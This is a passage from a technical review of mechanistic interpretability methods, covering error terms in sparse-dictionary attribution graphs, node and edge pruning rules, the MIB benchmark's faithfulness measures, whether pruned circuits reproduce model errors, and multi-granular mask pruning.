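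The error terms can't perform the task alone, however. Marks and colleagues also ablated the nodes in their graphs and left the rest of the model running. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, even when every error term stayed in place. At least on these tasks, the model needs both the features and the error terms.

### Damage and repair in Gemma-2-2B

Other researchers later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model with public dictionaries, using the task of agreement across a relative clause. They described their results as preliminary, but also found that removing residual-stream error terms did far more damage than removing attention and MLP error terms.

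The linear scores seem to have been reliable here. At the two tokens where the most important error terms occur, the scores correlated almost perfectly with the isolated effects of residual-stream error terms. The researchers also discarded prompts on which the model wasn't confident, keeping 16,433 of 50,538. Faithfulness divides by the difference between the full model's metric and the fully ablated model's, so a few prompts where that difference is close to zero can dominate the average.

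The main experiment replaced the residual-stream error terms at the final token with their averages in all but the last two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, while the error terms remained ablated, raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. Most of the damage therefore seems to pass through a small group of features in the later part of the model.

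Repairing most of the damage took many features, whereas the researchers had expected to need only one, the feature for a plural subject at layer 18. A long chain of error terms precedes this feature. The researchers suggested that the model builds the feature gradually and that the error terms contain its intermediate stages. Spreading a feature's representation over several layers is called cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on one layer might capture the finished feature but miss its earlier stages. If the error terms did nothing else, restoring the finished feature alone would have repaired all the damage. Since it did not, the researchers revised their hypothesis to cover a group of features and accepted that it probably doesn't explain every error term.

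Other explanations also fit the repair:

- The error terms may contain ordinary features that the dictionaries failed to learn. The researchers find it odd that about a dozen dictionaries in a row would miss the same features on such a common task.
- They may contain an older, redundant mechanism that the model still uses alongside its main one. The researchers doubt this because removing a side mechanism shouldn't cause so much damage.
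- Some information may pass from one error term to the next and reach the output without going through the restored features. This would explain why the repair was incomplete.
- Removing an error term may give later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive, so that they fail whatever information the error term contained.

The last explanation can't be complete. Patching in error terms from a prompt with the other grammatical number made the model favour the other verb form, so the error terms must contain some information about the subject. Both explanations could still be partly right.

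The repair is also weaker evidence for gradual construction than it appears. If features in layers 18 and 19 carry information to later layers about whether the subject is plural, restoring them would repair almost any earlier damage to that information, whether to partial features, missing features or attention heads. The experiment shows where the effect of the error terms goes, but not what they contain.

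Further ablations showed that the damage builds up over many layers. Removing a short run of consecutive error terms before layer 10 left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, while removing those from layers 11 to 18 lowered it to about 0.3. Removing eight consecutive error terms also did more damage than removing sets of features with larger total linear scores. The linear scores were accurate for individual error terms, so the terms apparently interact in ways that the sum of their scores doesn't capture. The researchers caution that the comparison is noisy, and that the rest of the model may compensate for some ablations but not others.

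### When the error term moves

If a researcher patches a feature and holds the error term at the same site fixed, that is simply part of the intervention. Error terms at later sites are another matter, because the patch changes the activations from which they are computed. Let Δx be the real change in a later activation, and let D be the change that the dictionary's features decode to. The error term then changes by

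Δε = Δx − D

An attribution graph keeps its error terms constant, which amounts to assuming that Δε is zero. Li measured how far Δε is from zero for dictionaries trained on the residual stream.

In the five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, the features that entered or left the selection after an intervention decoded to a change longer than Δx, the actual change in the model's activation. The median ratio of the two lengths ranged from 1.25 to 1.72 across the pairs. A change in the error term cancelled the excess.

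The three-feature example from the previous section shows how this can happen. The three activations changed by −0.1, −3.0 and 2.9. If the features' directions have length one and are at right angles, D has length √(0.1² + 3.0² + 2.9²) = 4.17. If the model's activation moved by only 0.3, the error term must have moved by at least 3.87. Li proves that when one feature replaces another, the length of their combined decoded change is at least the cutoff times the distance between their directions, minus three times the largest change in any feature's score. Here the bound is 3.0 × 1.41 − 3 × 0.2 = 3.64.

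A ReLU dictionary avoids these jumps, but its error term still changes. In the ReLU pair that Li tested, the features that turned on or off decoded to a change only 0.045 times as long as Δx. But all the features together accounted for a median of just 38% of the change along the direction the activation moved. The other 62% must have been in the error term, although this dictionary misses only about 22% of the layer's variance. The error term can therefore account for a much larger share of an intervention's effect than of the activation.

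To see how this affects predictions of the output, Li ran a write-back test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M:

1. Change one feature at layer 3 and measure the resulting change in the logit difference between the two verb forms.
2. Use a graph to predict the feature activations at layer 4 after the same change.
3. In a run without the change, write these predicted activations into layer 4 but keep the error term from before the intervention.
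4. Run the remaining layers and compare the change in the logit difference with the real one.

Over 4,893 interventions, the standard graph had a mean absolute error of 0.146. The margin graph, which selects the features again and predicts their activations much more accurately, had an error of 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

The standard graph does better because two omissions partly cancel. The graph leaves out the jumps of features that enter or leave, and the write-back leaves out the movement of the error term that would have offset those jumps. The margin graph corrects only the first omission. In the three-feature example, the site actually moved by 0.3. Writing back the correct activations with the old error term would move it by 4.17, while writing back the standard graph's predictions would move it by 0.22. The test covers one task and one pair of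 dictionaries, but the same thing should happen wherever entering and leaving features cause most of the decoded change.

The problem becomes more serious when a prediction has to pass through a middle layer. Li changed a feature at layer 3 and predicted the feature activations at layer 5, passing different information from layer 4 to the next block. An error of 1 is what one would get by predicting no change:

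| Change passed on from layer 4 | Features at layer 5 | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded from the standard graph's features | original selection | 0.884 |
| Decoded from the margin graph's features | selected again | 0.999 |
| Decoded from the exact features | selected again | 0.996 |
| Whole activation, predicted with derivatives | selected again | 0.053 |
| Whole activation, computed exactly | selected again | 0.029 |

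The gap between 0.884 and 0.053 reflects both the error term and the standard graph's use of its original selection at layer 5. Comparing the third row with the last isolates the effect of the error term. Both use exact values at layer 4 and select again at layer 5, but the third row omits the change in the error term, which raises the error from 0.029 to 0.996. Without that change, even the exact activation of every feature at the middle layer was almost useless. Li therefore recommends passing changes through the model as whole activations and converting them to features only at the last layer.

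These results matter for predictions that follow a path from feature to feature. They don't undermine the linear score of a single feature, because the gradient behind that score passes through the whole activation, including the error term, at every later site. Marks and colleagues include edges into error terms, which capture to first order how those terms change, whereas attribution graphs omit these changes. The omission is probably less damaging in a transcoder graph than in Li's two-layer test, because transcoders replace only the MLPs. Other contributions continue along the residual stream without passing through a dictionary at each layer, so the graph loses only the changes in the MLP error terms.

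## Pruned graphs tested as a whole, and attempts to rank mixed nodes together

Accurate scores are useful only if the graph left after pruning still behaves like the model. That depends on the scores, the pruning rule, and how the remaining nodes work once everything else has been ablated.

### Pruning rules

The simplest rules, an absolute threshold and a fixed number of top scorers, use each node's score by itself. With a fixed number, the researcher must also choose between signed and absolute scores. Signed scores favour nodes that support the answer, while absolute scores also keep nodes that work against it.

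Replacing a head with its features can change the result of any of these rules. Suppose a graph has three heads, H, K and L, with linear scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. A researcher then replaces H with feature A (0.55), feature B (0.32), feature C (−0.40) and an error term (0.03), whose scores add up to H's 0.50.

| Rule | Kept with H whole | Kept with H split | Sum of kept scores after the split |
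|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score above 0.2 | H, K | A, B, C, K | 0.77 |
| Two highest absolute scores | H, K | A, C | 0.15 |
| Two highest signed scores | H, K | A, B | 0.87 |
| Largest absolute scores that make up 80% of their total | H, K | A, B, C, K | 0.77 |

The full graph has a total score of 0.90. Both rules that keep two nodes now drop K, although nothing about K has changed. Ranking by absolute score keeps two features that nearly cancel, while ranking by signed score drops C, which makes H's features look stronger than H itself. The threshold works well here only because H has a few large features. In the earlier example, it would delete all twenty of the head's features, since each scored 0.04.

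A cumulative rule works better than a fixed threshold when there are many small features. Suppose three nodes account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the total. A rule that keeps the largest nodes until they reach 80% keeps the first two. If the researcher divides the largest node into twenty equal features of 2.5% each, the rule keeps the nodes with 30% and 20%, then twelve of the features. A fixed threshold would keep either all twenty features or none.

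Ameisen and colleagues apply a cumulative rule to each node's influence on the output through the whole graph. If w_ij is the weight of the edge from node j to node i, they first convert the edges entering each node into shares:

A_ij = |w_ij| / Σₖ |w_ik|

The matrix A contains the influence along single edges, A² the influence along paths of two edges, and so on. Adding paths of every length gives

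B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is the sum of its entries in B for the output logits, weighted by the probability of each output. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

Error terms have no incoming edges in these graphs, so influence traced backward from the output stops at them. If error terms and features both count toward the 80%, a badly reconstructed site can cause features to be pruned from the graph.

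Because the shares use absolute weights, opposing features also raise the apparent influence of their site. Suppose one node has an edge of 2 to the output and two others have edges of 1 and −1. The first node's share is 2/4, or 50%. Replacing it with two features whose edges are 3 and −1 leaves the net contribution at 2, but the two features' combined share is 4/6, or 67%. Attribution graphs with fixed attention weights treat heads as part of the edges, so this rule has not had to rank features against heads.

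Ge and colleagues' method, hierarchical attribution, prunes the graph during the backward pass. If a node's score is below the threshold when the gradient reaches it, the method removes the node and stops the gradient there, so earlier nodes get no credit for effects that pass through it. This removes side branches in a single pass, but it makes the choice of grain more important. Suppose an embedding affects the output only through the twenty features that score 0.04 each. With a threshold of 0.1, the method removes all twenty, and the embedding's score falls to zero. If the graph had contained the whole head instead, the embedding would have kept its score.

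### Many nodes removed at once

Even exact isolated effects don't guarantee a faithful graph, because the joint effect of removing nodes also includes their interactions. A graph that keeps 1% of GPT-2's 32,491 edges removes about 32,170 of them, which form more than 500 million pairs. Most of these pairs may barely interact, but they far outnumber the isolated effects. The clearest case is a set of redundant heads, whose isolated effects can all be zero, so an exact ranking removes all of them and the behaviour disappears.

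Another difference is that isolated effects are measured in an otherwise intact model, whereas in a small pruned graph nearly every node has its source-run value and the few that remain must produce the behaviour. A gradient from the base run may therefore fail to predict a node's effect in the pruned graph, even if it predicts the isolated effect perfectly.

EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of the two inputs, so it measures each component while the rest of the network is in states between those of the base and source runs. This may explain why it can improve a graph even though it doesn't estimate isolated effects. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues reported that EAP-IG's graphs were more faithful than those of plain edge attribution patching (EAP). Yet both methods' graphs included most of the nodes that earlier researchers had found through real patching, so Hanna and colleagues concluded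 that overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for testing faithfulness. This weakens the earlier evidence from Syed and colleagues, who had judged EAP by such overlap.

GIM may show the opposite trade-off. On factual prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, its overlap with the true top five heads was 21.8 percentage points lower than that of plain linear scores. Zhang and Wang note that GIM was designed to produce faithful graphs of edges, and conclude that accuracy on edges is a separate goal from accuracy on single components.

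### The MIB benchmark

Researchers had tested pruning methods on different tasks, models and graph sizes, which made their results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

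For a graph C, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the graph recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible if pruning removes parts that work against the answer.

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, finding parts that help with a task and reproducing what the model does. They therefore use two measures, each calculated over a range of graph sizes k:

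- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f dk, is higher for graphs that perform the task well. For this measure they keep the highest signed scores.
- The integrated circuit–model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, is lower for graphs that match the full model. For this measure they keep the highest absolute scores.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) kept both measures, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used CMD to test RelP scores for nodes and edges.

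Edin and colleagues object that CMD can get worse when a method correctly identifies a component with a strong negative effect, because including that component in the graph lowers faithfulness. In the split-head example, A and C have the two largest effects, but a graph of just those two recovers only 0.15 of 0.90, or about 17%, if effects add up. The objection is fair if the goal is to find important nodes, but A and C alone are a poor choice if the goal is a small graph that behaves like the model.

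The integrals also give small graphs very little weight. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines, so the graph with half of all edges determines 40% of the result, while the four graphs with 1% of the edges or fewer together determine only 1.4%. A method whose graphs failed completely with up to 1% of the edges and were perfect with 2% or more would have a CMD of about 0.01, which is close to the best score in the benchmark. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method's graphs are faithful when they are small enough for a person to read.

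### What the benchmark found for edges and neurons

In these CMD results, lower values are better. The EAP-IG column is for the version that blends the input embeddings.

| Model and task | Exact edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG | Neurons, linear score | Neurons, integrated gradients | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
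| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | not run | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC Challenge | not run | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Exact patching produced the best graph for GPT-2, but for Qwen its graph was much worse than those from either approximation. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes so long, and an edge's effect measured in isolation may not predict what happens when many edges are missing. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. Uniform gradient sampling, a mask-based method that considers many edges together, wasn't the best overall either.

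A test on a model with a known circuit raises another doubt about the exact patching results. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a particular IOI circuit and checked whether each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. They used AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the circuit outranks a random edge from outside it. EAP scored 0.73, but exact patching scored only 0.28. Noise from a small sample would normally push the score toward 0.5, so a score this far below 0.5 seems to have a more systematic cause.

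EAP-IG was the best method on average, but its advantage over EAP depends on the measure. In the table, it is much better than EAP only for Qwen on IOI. Its lead is larger in CPR, with 1.85 against 1.20 for GPT-2 on IOI and 3.20 against 1.29 for Gemma. A CPR of 3.20 means that the pruned graphs favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did, so they don't reproduce the model's behaviour even though they are good at the task.

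Zhang and Wang report that their second-order correction also improves results on MIB's faithfulness measures, except on Gemma-2-2B. In their timings, the choice of score adds only seconds to the total time, while evaluating the graphs at all ten sizes takes about 12 to 24 minutes.

### Counting size across grains

To compare graphs of different grains, MIB needs a common measure of size. It counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. A neuron, which in MIB means any single dimension of an activation vector, counts as a fraction of those edges:

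|C| = Σ (neurons of u that are in the graph) / (all neurons of u)

where the sum runs over the edges (u, v) in the graph. If the vector has 768 dimensions, keeping one of them therefore costs 1/768 as much as keeping the whole node.

Under this rule, the number of edges needed to include a head depends on its depth. In GPT-2, an edge can enter a later layer at 37 places: the query, key and value inputs of the twelve heads and the input of the MLP. A first-layer head has 11 × 37 edges to later layers, one to the MLP in its own layer and one to the output, or 409 edges. A last-layer head has only 2. The 1% graph allows 324 edges, so it can't include any whole head from the first layer, however important that head is.

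Mueller and colleagues ran their node methods on neurons because one whole component could exceed the limit for a small graph and leave the graph empty. The benchmark's "node" results therefore don't show how well a list of whole heads would work.

They report that node-level graphs do poorly on both measures because each node brings many edges with it. Keeping even a single neuron retains a fraction of all its outgoing edges, while an edge-level graph can keep only the edge that matters. But their CPR results include exceptions. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients for neurons scored 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG. On the same task in Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 1.71 and 1.64.

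The size formula doesn't cover dictionary features. The obvious extension would count a feature as one divided by the number of features in the dictionary, but doubling the dictionary would then halve each feature's size, even if the features in use stayed the same. Counting only active features would make a feature's size vary from prompt to prompt. It is even harder to assign a size to an error term, which has as many dimensions as the whole activation but may contain only a small part of it.

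A separate part of MIB tests whether a method can isolate a chosen concept, such as the carried digit in an addition. Sparse autoencoder features did no better there than ordinary dimensions of the activation. This test intervenes on a single site, so it doesn't show whether a pruned graph of features is more or less faithful than a graph of neurons.

### Graphs that don't reproduce the model's errors

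Faithfulness averages over prompts, so a graph can score well even if it fails on most of the prompts that the model itself gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated how often a graph gives the same answer as the model, with separate percentages for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, they counted whichever of the two names in the sentence had the higher logit as the answer.

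The tests covered a circuit of 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and graphs from three automated methods. Of these methods, ACDC removes edges using actual activation patching, and Edge Pruning learns a mask for each edge. In each test, every part of the model outside the graph was set to its average activation.

| Graph | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
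|---|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Random guessing between two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. The pruned graphs reproduce fewer because they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one, so pruning has removed whatever misled the model. Three of the methods pruned the graph to match the model's full output distribution, not just its correct answers.

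One reason is that GPT-2 rarely fails at this task. It made errors on only 225 of 26,000 test prompts (0.9%). Suppose that a head changes the logit difference by −3 on those 225 prompts and has no effect on the others. Its average effect is −0.026, so a threshold of 0.1 removes the head, even though it may cause the errors. A perfectly accurate linear score wouldn't help, because averaging over prompts removes the information.

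The rarity of wrong answers doesn't fully explain the difference. On ARC Challenge, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 430 of the 1,119 examples used to build the graph, yet a graph with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Some of this difference arises because the model's top two options are often nearly tied when it is wrong, so any small change can reverse its answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues controlled for this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins between the top two options. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Challenge, with 2% of the edges, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% for errors. On IOI, the graphs still reproduced errors less often than correct answers after matching.

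Giving more weight to wrong answers during pruning helped only partly. When wrong answers made up half of ACDC's objective on IOI, agreement on them rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding heads back to the manual circuit worked better. The researchers used gradients to choose candidate heads at particular token positions, then tested them with real interventions. Adding 63 of these head-position pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Similar random additions did less well, as did a constant shift toward the wrong name. Such a shift can still reproduce many errors without representing their cause, so Zhang, Geng and colleagues treat error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

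### Learning masks for several grains together

Instead of scoring nodes separately and then pruning, a researcher can train the choice of nodes directly. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, do this for whole attention and MLP blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time. Each node i has a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1, which blends its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt:

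hᵢ = mᵢ · hᵢ(clean) + (1 − mᵢ) · hᵢ(corrupted)

A mask of 1 leaves the node unchanged, and a mask of 0 patches it. The model passes the blended activations to later layers, so each mask is trained with all the others in effect. This lets the method account for redundancy and other interactions that are missed when each node's effect is measured separately.

The training objective is

(1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ Σ L₀(mᵢ)

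L_faith measures how far the pruned model's output is from the original's, and L_task rewards the right answer over a wrong alternative. L₀(mᵢ) is the estimated probability that mask i is above zero, so the last term favours graphs with fewer nodes. The coefficient λ sets the balance, and Haider and colleagues used values from 0.7 to 0.95.

After training, they round each mask to 0 or 1. If a block's mask is 0, the masks of everything inside it also become 0. If the block remains, its heads and neurons can still be removed individually. Keeping a component therefore doesn't require keeping everything inside it, which avoids the contradiction of keeping a head whole while pruning part of its output.

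On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the method removed far more heads than Edge Pruning, but its output was less faithful:

| Method | Heads removed | MLP neurons removed | Edges removed | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-granular node pruning | 76.4% | 73.6% | 93.73% | 0.466 |
| Edge Pruning | 43.05% | 0% | 94.77% | 0.169 |

Node pruning leaves fewer heads than Edge Pruning (34 compared with 82) but slightly more edges, so which graph is smaller depends on what one counts. Edge Pruning can't remove single neurons, so its zero in that column reflects the method's design and not a finding about GPT-2. Node pruning keeps six MLP blocks but removes about 47% of their neurons, which a graph of whole MLPs would have retained.

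Results in an earlier version of the paper suggest that the methods may have stopped at different points on a similar trade-off between the number of heads kept and divergence. Edge Pruning kept 41 heads with a divergence of 0.360, and node pruning kept 21 with a divergence of 0.600. In all four results across the two versions, fewer heads go with a higher divergence, though the versions may not be fully comparable. A fair test would set both methods to the same number of heads and compare the divergence. On the greater-than task, node pruning did well by both measures of size, removing 93.8% of the heads and 99.21% of the edges.

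In a follow-up on IOI, pruning edges after nodes raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1%. The divergence fell slightly, from 0.644 to 0.626, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. In the earlier version's comparison, node pruning needed about 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 33 for Edge Pruning and 73 for EAP.

### The exchange rate between grains

Training the masks together doesn't settle how much a head should count relative to a neuron. The penalty determines this. The earlier version of the paper used a separate coefficient for each grain:

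| Grain | Penalty coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the MLP's hidden layer | 5.0 |
| Attention heads | 3.0 |
| MLP output neurons | 1.5 |
| Attention neurons | 1.5 |
| Attention blocks | 0.2 |
| MLP blocks | 0.1 |

Haider and colleagues chose small coefficients for whole blocks so that training wouldn't remove large parts of the model too easily. The current version scales each grain's total penalty to between 0 and 1, then replaces the six coefficients with a single λ.

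The scaling still implies a relative weight for each kind of node. If it divides each total by the number of nodes, GPT-2's 144 heads have the same maximum total penalty as its 36,864 hidden MLP neurons, so removing one head reduces the penalty as much as removing 256 neurons. This ratio follows from the model's architecture, not from how much either kind of node affects the output or how easily a person can interpret it. Similarly, the penalty per feature in a dictionary of 24,576 features would depend on the dictionary's width.

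The method doesn't include dictionary features or error terms. If each head had its own dictionary, the parent and child rule would extend naturally to them, with the head as the parent and its features and error term as the children. A dictionary trained on a whole attention layer is harder to handle, because a feature spread over several heads would have several parents. Removing one of those heads should remove only part of the feature, which a single mask can't represent.

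The masks also select nodes without ranking them. A node that survives at one value of λ may be essential or barely useful enough to offset its penalty. Haider and colleagues found similar pruning patterns across five random starting points for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, so the selection seems fairly stable, but this doesn't test whether the remaining heads and neurons are the most important.

None of these studies ranks whole heads and dictionary features together and then checks the ranking by actually ablating them. Marks and colleagues test graphs that combine features with error terms but contain no heads, and Kramár and colleagues report heads and neurons separately. Mueller and colleagues leave the wider problem to future work. Their benchmark separates the search for good units from the search for circuits, and they suggest studying the two together, with units that may exist at several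 levels of granularity.
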